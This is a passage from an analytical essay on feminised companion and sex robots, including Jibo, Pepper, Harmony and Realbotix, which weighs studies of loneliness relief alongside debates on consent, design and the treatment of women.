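In BroadAgenda, Strengers argues more broadly against artificial companions. Caregiving has the same low status as housework, and the wife drought has made carers scarce too, so companies offer machines to do this work. Strengers accepts that some of these are useful but argues that they "cannot completely replicate the emotional and social care that a person can provide". She also worries that the machines could halt some of the progress made as ideas of masculinity have begun to include caregiving. She and Kennedy also cite Turkle's finding that technology can make people communicate less with one another and feel lonelier.

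Strengers and Kennedy concede, however, that women stand to gain most from the present generation of social robots, because they live longer than men and are therefore more likely to develop conditions such as dementia. This complicates the argument, because a robot that comforts an old woman may also give her son an excuse not to visit.

Hester focuses on emotional labour, the effort of producing feelings in other people, for instance by cheering them up or making them feel cared for. Household machines were once meant to relieve people of drudgery so that they would have time for each other. With companion robots, as Hester puts it, "we've inadvertently automated quality time" instead, because today's machines handle conversation better than laundry.

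In the Jibo video, mothers still organise the birthday party, knead the dough and prepare the Thanksgiving meal. The father has no lines, and a single man uses the robot as a kind of butler and substitute parent. Hester refers to Jibo as "he", so the family keeps its old division of labour even though the robot is not feminised.

Hester attributes the demand to lack of time. She cites a 2013 survey in which 86 per cent of nurses had left some care undone on their last shift, most often comforting or talking with patients. She proposes that machines do the lifting, hoisting and bathing so that carers have time to talk. But Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University, in The Conversation's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), note that current companion systems can't wash or dress anyone or help a person up after a fall. Technology is best at monitoring and prompting,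 such as detecting a fall and alerting somebody. Most humanoids run for 90 minutes to five hours on a charge.

### Do robots relieve loneliness?

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025) give the most favourable estimate in *Wired for companionship*. They combined 19 studies of older adults, with 1,083 participants in total, and found that social robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations, which they consider a large effect. The benefit was greater in nursing homes and other institutions than in private homes. But 11 of the 19 studies had no control group, and the pattern of results suggested that small studies with disappointing findings had gone unpublished.

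Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, were stricter and accepted only randomised trials. They found eight, with 611 participants, covering computerised training as well as robots. Depression fell slightly, by 0.25 standard deviations. They found no significant effect on loneliness, but they had only three trials to go on, with about 200 people in total. They estimated a reduction of 0.67, with a margin of error running from a very large benefit to serious harm. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the best kind of evidence is still too thin to settle the question.

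One of those three trials used Pepper with 33 people in care homes over two weeks. It found no significant change in loneliness, as Murayama and Takase (2025) report in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*.

Murayama and Takase's own trial had a better result. They recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo, and gave about half of them a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group than in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but less than half the 7 points the researchers had treated as meaningful when planning the trial. Of the 68 people who finished, 64 were women, which fits Strengers and Kennedy's view of who stands to benefit.

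However, trained operators wrote the robot's side of the conversation. Working in shifts around the clock, they listened to each message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Relatives could also send messages through it. The participants were therefore receiving human care from paid workers through the robot. The control group received no service, so the trial can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of having a kind stranger available at any hour. A comparison with the same operators on the telephone would help.

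The trial also provides some evidence on the fear that artificial companions displace people. Murayama and Takase asked how often participants met or telephoned friends and relatives, and found no significant difference between the groups. However, four weeks is too short to rule out a gradual withdrawal. None of these trials followed the sons and husbands who might otherwise have provided some of the care, so Strengers's concern about men remains untested.

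Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference in how well humanoids, voice assistants and robotic pets such as PARO, a baby seal, eased loneliness. Only four of their studies used a humanoid, so they could have missed a real difference. But if a robotic seal can comfort a lonely person about as well as a humanoid can, designers don't need to model artificial companions on a bride to provide companionship.

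### After Pepper and Gatebox

SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, after producing about 27,000. Jibo was even shorter-lived. Hester recounts that it went on sale in 2017 for $900, unable to read a bedtime story or do several other things promised in the video, and that its owners learned in 2019 that the company's servers would shut down. Many mourned it, and some tried to reverse engineer it to keep it running. Akihiko Kondo, a Gatebox owner who had held a wedding with the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in 2018, had a similar experience in 2020, when the company ended the service that let him talk to her.

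In these cases, the maker controls a relationship the owner has come to depend on. A human wife can also leave, but a company cannot end the marriage by discontinuing a product. This danger has little to do with stereotypes, so redesigning the companion's personality would not protect owners from it.

Most newer characters work without special hardware. Comfort Companions, a British pilot that Galvez Trigo and Willis describe, offers AI-generated personas to older people who live alone. A social enterprise runs it with Age UK South Gloucestershire, whose volunteers help people learn to use the app. The personas are intended as a stopgap to support people waiting for a human befriender.

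Ani is much closer to Hikari. Elon Musk's company xAI added her to its Grok chatbot in July 2025 as an anime-style young woman in a short black dress who flirts with users and becomes more intimate the more they talk to her. She is devoted to the user, as Hikari is, but has none of the few household duties that Hikari's makers gave their bride, such as dimming the lights or adjusting the heating.

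## Sex robots, consent and the treatment of women

The American company Abyss Creations developed Harmony, a life-size silicone sex doll with a robotic head, under its RealDoll brand. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist who studies intimacy and technology, said in *Sex and Robots* (Hogan, 2019), an interview for the Irish magazine Hot Press, that Harmony could smile and move its head a little but did not move below the neck. The owner poses the body by hand and can swap the face, which attaches with magnets.

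An app supplies the conversation, and in 2019 a customer could buy it without the doll for $20. Strengers and Kennedy write that the owner can use the app to choose a voice and select from 18 personality traits, including jealous, shy and insecure. They add that Harmony remembers its user's favourite food, as "any good smart wife should". Tanja Kubes, a gender researcher then in Munich, reports in *New Materialist Perspectives on Sex Robots* (2019) that the list had shrunk to 12 traits by that year, losing "shy", "quiet" and "innocent" but keeping "jealous", "moody" and "insecure". The owner chooses the jealousy and can remove it, even if a jealous partner sounds less compliant than a sitcom housewife.

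Strengers and Kennedy don't condemn anyone for wanting a sex robot, writing that they are "not here to vilify anyone's kinks". In BroadAgenda, Strengers says most men who buy sex robots want some form of relationship with a woman and for some reason can't have one, so they value the conversation and company as well as the sex. Strengers and Kennedy object to the design, which they say embodies a pornographic idea of female sexiness that "in some cases" celebrates sex without consent.

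Strengers may be too generous about the buyers' motives. Harper, Lievesley and Wanless (2022), in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*, cite small surveys in which up to 70 per cent of doll owners said the doll was mainly for sex. The rest had another main reason, such as intimacy or photography, and plenty of owners presumably want a doll for sex and for something else.

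### From the bedroom to other people

Paxling reports that the chapter on Harmony treats "robotic rape" and violence towards sex robots as a danger to women, because the way people treat robots is bound up with their other relationships. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A sex robot is always available to its owner.
2. Using it can rehearse sex without consent.
3. Rehearsal shapes the owner's attitudes.
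4. Women bear the result.

Sellers openly advertise that the robots are always available. Kubes quotes one maker's promise of a robot that is always "ready to talk or play", and Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) includes a sales pitch for a machine that "will never betray you". This availability is worrying only because the robot also imitates a person. A vibrator is always available too, but it doesn't imitate a person, and few people think it teaches its owner anything about men. Gersen (2019), in the law review essay *Sex Lex Machina*, also distinguishes sex robots from sex toys on the ground that the robot is supposed to simulate being with someone.

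A harder objection to the idea of rehearsal is that a machine has no will to override. Eskens (2017) describes a puzzle about consent in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?* Sex with children or unconscious people is wrong because they can't give valid consent. A robot can't either, so the same rule seems to forbid sex with robots, yet most people intuitively think it's permissible. One possible answer is that the rule doesn't apply to robots because its purpose is to protect somebody, and a robot isn't a person who needs protection.

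In *Robots rape and representation*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks whether an act with a robot might represent rape without being rape. A man who acts out an assault on a doll has harmed no one, but the scene still means something, and other people can reasonably find it contemptible. This argument applies best to a user who wants to imagine force, or to a robot designed to protest, and much less to a lonely man who talks to Harmony over dinner. People also disagree about what robot sex means. In a 2017 survey that Gersen cites, 14 per cent of adults said it would count as intercourse, 33 per cent thought it was more like masturbation, and 27 per cent said neither.

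Even if the act does represent rape, it may not change the person who does it. Devlin argues that people are good at telling fantasy from reality, and that many have fantasies about non-consent that don't affect how they behave. Harper and colleagues describe the possibility that a doll is a safe outlet, which would make its owner less dangerous. Kubes argues that if treating a robot as an object made people objectify each other, then feeling empathy for a robot should make them kinder. All of these are possible, and deciding between them takes more than reasoning.

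Devlin points out that the market for sex robots is tiny. In 2019 she knew of three or four places working on moving sex robots, and Abyss Creations had about 15 people on its factory floor. Even a strong effect on owners would therefore reach few women. However, Devlin also accepts that the robots' looks contribute to the same body-image problems as other media. A picture of Harmony can affect how people who have never met an owner see their bodies, whether or not owners rehearse behaviour with their robots.

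### Can a product say no?

According to Paxling, Strengers and Kennedy propose building affirmative consent into the robot so that its owner couldn't take silence for a yes. In *Robot sex and consent* (2017), Lily Frank and Sven Nyholm ask whether a robot's consent is conceivable, possible and desirable, and find reasons for answering each question either way. Much depends on whether consent requires free will and consciousness. If it does, Harmony can say "yes" but can't consent, and the proposal has to work by giving the owner practice in seeking consent.

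In a 2020 paper, E. M. Kaufman analysed how users of Club RealDoll, an online forum, discussed an early version of Harmony's app. According to Culture Reframed's *Reprogramming consent*, which reproduces the paper's abstract with a commentary, users had to hold a conversation with the character before it would agree to virtual sex. Some were angry that they had to interact at all, and others looked for workarounds. Kaufman concluded that the game-like format promoted "flawed internal ethics", but that designers could rework it to make the role of consent clearer.

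A user of the game can always get a yes eventually by talking for long enough, and so learns that "no" means "not yet", which is close to the opposite of affirmative consent. Designers could make a refusal final for the evening, but the owner could still change the personality settings or switch the software off.

The owner could also ignore the refusal of a robot whose body can't move. This is a serious problem for the proposal. For a man who wanted to rehearse rape, a robot that says no and then lies still would be better practice than a silent doll, which gives him no refusal to override. Consent features might therefore help a well-meaning owner but make the product worse in the hands of the owner who most worries Strengers and Kennedy.

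*RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026) reports that some of RealDoll's next robots will give spoken lessons on consent, and that users must learn about consent before the robot will have sex. Twelve owners were testing early versions in October 2026, and the company expected the robots to sell for between $21,000 and $24,000. A lesson has an advantage over a simulated refusal because it can teach that sex with a person requires consent without implying that the robot has wishes. But if owners have to finish the lesson before sex, impatient ones may treat it as something to get through, like the conversation in the old app.

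### Richardson, Devlin and Kubes

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robots, opposes all sex robots. She proposed a campaign against them in her position paper *The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'* (Richardson, 2015). The paper responds to David Levy, an advocate of robot sex who took prostitution as a model for it. In her account, a man who buys sex treats himself as the only person in the encounter. He ignores what the seller feels, or imagines that she feels whatever he would like. One buyer she quotes compared buying sex to "renting a girlfriend or wife" from a catalogue. Richardson concludes that a machine built on this model will strengthen the habit of switching off empathy. She told Feminist Current that she wanted to "radically disconnect the idea of sex from rape".

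Levy suggested that robots might reduce prostitution. Richardson answers that dolls and vibrators already exist, yet the share of men who reported ever paying for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. Those figures don't rule out Levy's suggestion, because the share might have risen more without dolls and vibrators.

Richardson's analogy has a bigger weakness. She objects to prostitution because a man treats a person as a thing, but a robot is a thing. Kubes similarly argues that calling sex with robots slavery credits the robot with some of the humanity its critics say it lacks. Richardson doesn't need the robot to be a victim, because she is concerned with the buyer's habits and how they affect other people. But then her case for abolition depends on the claim that those habits carry over from robots to people, as Strengers and Kennedy's argument does.

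Devlin (2015) replied within weeks with *In defence of sex machines*. She shares some of Richardson's misgivings about stereotypes but calls a ban shortsighted. She argues that a machine is "a blank slate", so designers needn't give it a binary gender or build it for men, and that it might have uses in therapy. By 2019 she was suggesting a "sex duvet" that would hug, vibrate and soothe. She also told Hogan that there was "zero evidence" for the increase in sexual violence that campaigners feared. That was a fair answer to a confident prediction, but with so few robots in use, nobody could have expected much evidence either way. Devlin doesn't expect design to cure misogyny, which she considers too deep-rooted to "engineer out".

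Kubes takes the idea of a new shape further. She finds RealDoll's bodies "horrific" from a feminist point of view, but she thinks feminists who reject the whole technology give up their chance to influence it. Her model is the vibrator. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Kinsey studied reported using one in 1953, while more than half of American women did by about 2008. Kubes credits much of this increase to designs that stopped imitating a penis. She expects sex robots would look nothing like Harmony if their makers began with what the machine should do instead of whom it should resemble.

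Kubes's proposal would remove the pornographic woman and most of the danger of rehearsing anything on a woman's likeness, but it would also remove the companion. Devlin has found that some owners act out a relationship with the doll as a partner, and a duvet is a poor substitute for a partner or a smart wife. Kubes's design therefore suits people who want a better sex toy. Strengers and Kennedy still have the harder job of redesigning a character that someone wants to live with. In 2026 van der Horst and Puzio argued that varying the body isn't enough and that designers need to rethink sexuality and identity more broadly, according to Robophilosophy's *New Perspectives on Queering Sex Robots* (2026).

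The law has mostly not regulated the use of sex robots at home. Gersen recounts how, in 2018, Houston's council stopped a Canadian company from opening a shop where customers could try, rent or buy sex robots. The council banned sexual contact with humanlike devices on business premises but did not restrict private use. Devlin describes the products as dolls that moaned a bit rather than robots.

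### Testing the carry-over claim

Maines complains that *The Smart Wife* contains a great deal about what might happen and very little about how to measure what has happened. To show that feminised machines are making people treat women worse, researchers would need to know how people behaved before the machines arrived, and she finds little data in the book from before 2000. She adds that rudeness to subordinates is not new and that people are also rude to subordinates of their own sex. Strengers and Kennedy could reply that changing a product is cheap and that nobody should have to wait for proof of harm, which is a decent argument for caution. But they need evidence to state the effect as a fact, as they do when they write that depictions of smart wives "are reflected back in how we treat people in general".

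Kaufman's forum study deals most directly with the machine itself. It shows what some Harmony users said about consent when talking to each other, which is probably franker than what they would tell an interviewer. It can't show that the app gave them those attitudes, some of which Kaufman's abstract describes as preconceived. Users who post on a forum may also differ from those who don't. Culture Reframed's commentary goes too far in stating that the game has harmful repercussions in real life, because Kaufman analysed posts and did not observe anyone's behaviour towards women.

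Harper and colleagues compared 158 owners of sex dolls with 135 people who didn't own one. The two groups were similar on most psychological traits, and owners scored lower on proclivity for sexual aggression. But owners were more likely to regard women as unknowable and the world as dangerous. Giddy's *What Do Sex Dolls Say About Men?* adds that they were more likely to see women as sex objects and to feel entitled to sex. The survey is therefore evidence against the prediction that owners are more dangerous, but it gives some support to the suspicion that they think worse of women.

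The study can't show whether the dolls contributed to either result, because a man who already finds women baffling may buy a doll for that reason. All the answers were self-reported, and owners who know that people want to ban their dolls have a motive to appear harmless. A study that questioned men before they bought a doll and again a few years later would be much more informative.

Another survey covered only doll owners. Its 217 respondents had an average age of about 43, and nearly 92 per cent were men, according to PsyPost's *Researchers astonished by the number of individuals who consider dolls to be their ideal romantic partner* (2022). The researchers compared 113 owners who regarded the doll as a partner with 104 who used it as a sex toy. The Swaddle's *Study Links Female Sex Doll Ownership With Hostility Toward Women* reports that those who saw the doll as an ideal partner tended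 to be more hostile towards women. Its headline overstates the finding, because a survey without non-owners can't link hostility to ownership.

The result is awkward for Kubes's suggestion that empathy for a machine might spread to people, which would predict less hostility among owners who treat the doll as a partner. Strengers's sympathetic buyer, who wants company as well as sex, looks more like the hostile group. The result does fit her and Kennedy's broader worry about the perfect artificial wife, since a man who thinks a doll is the ideal partner may be comparing women with it. But the hostility could easily have come first.

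These were also mostly surveys about dolls, which can't respond to their users as robots can. *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study* says that research on how people use sex dolls and sex robots is still in its early stages.

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to buy. As in the comparison of factory robots with and without a feminine voice, researchers could give the same software a woman's name for some participants and a man's for others. If people insulted or exploited the "female" version more, that wouldn't show that they go on to treat women worse. To test that, each participant would have to deal with a real woman afterwards, ideally one who didn't know which version they had used. Even then, an hour in a laboratory would be weak evidence about the effects of years with a doll.

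### From Harmony to Aria

RealDoll's parent company has meanwhile tried to distance itself from sex robots. Kubes noticed in 2019 that its publicity already avoided the term "sex robot". In July 2024 Tokens.com merged with the business and took the name Realbotix, and its chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, replaced RealDoll's founder, Matt McMullen, as the public face. Masterson, Li and Robert (2025), in *Rebranding Sex Robots*, analysed 86 texts from after the change: 37 articles and press releases, 36 videos and 13 web pages.

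Realbotix came to present its robots as socially intelligent companions and marketed them to museums, nursing homes and theme parks. Its flagship, Aria, cost $175,000 with a full body and couldn't walk. Much of Aria's technology, including the removable face, came from the company's sex robot. When an interviewer asked Kiguel about the link with sex dolls, he conceded it and said that business served a country with a "loneliness epidemic". The evidence that robots relieve loneliness is much weaker than he implied. He also distinguished Realbotix from AI companies that avoid adult content, so its move toward respectability was only partial.

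An analysis of publicity shows whom the company was trying to impress, but it can't show how customers use Aria. Investor channels made 13 of the 36 videos, and one of them disclosed a payment of $10,000 from Realbotix and a publicity firm. Kiguel was arguing at the time that the company, valued at about $20 million, should be worth at least ten times as much.

Realbotix is still in the sex business. According to Fullerton, one subsidiary makes its commercial humanoids and another, Intima, makes RealDolls. In November 2026 the humanoid subsidiary began taking orders for four tabletop models named Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar. Thompson (2026), in *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, describes them as essentially armless torsos. They can't do housework, so the only part of wifework they can do is conversation. MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available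 for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026) adds that customers will pay a subscription to interact with them, and that the first will ship in 2027.

Sue Ennis took over at RealDoll in March 2026. She told Fullerton that "a plethora of hetero males" had been deciding what the industry built, and that the board wanted a woman and a wider range of perspectives. Strengers and Kennedy recommend something close to this in their reboot, and the consent lessons may be one result. Kubes has since become more doubtful about how much such changes can achieve. In Gender-Blog's *Gibt es eine feministische KI?* ("Is there a feminist AI?"), a December 2026 interview about AI in general, she says more diverse teams are important but mostly treat the symptoms.

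RealDoll's newest product is Logan, a male doll that costs $6,999. Fullerton (2026) reports in *RealDoll's Logan* that it has none of the AI that the company has been promoting. It doesn't connect to anything, talk or even vibrate. Ennis had said in October of the new talking robots that "she will have memory".
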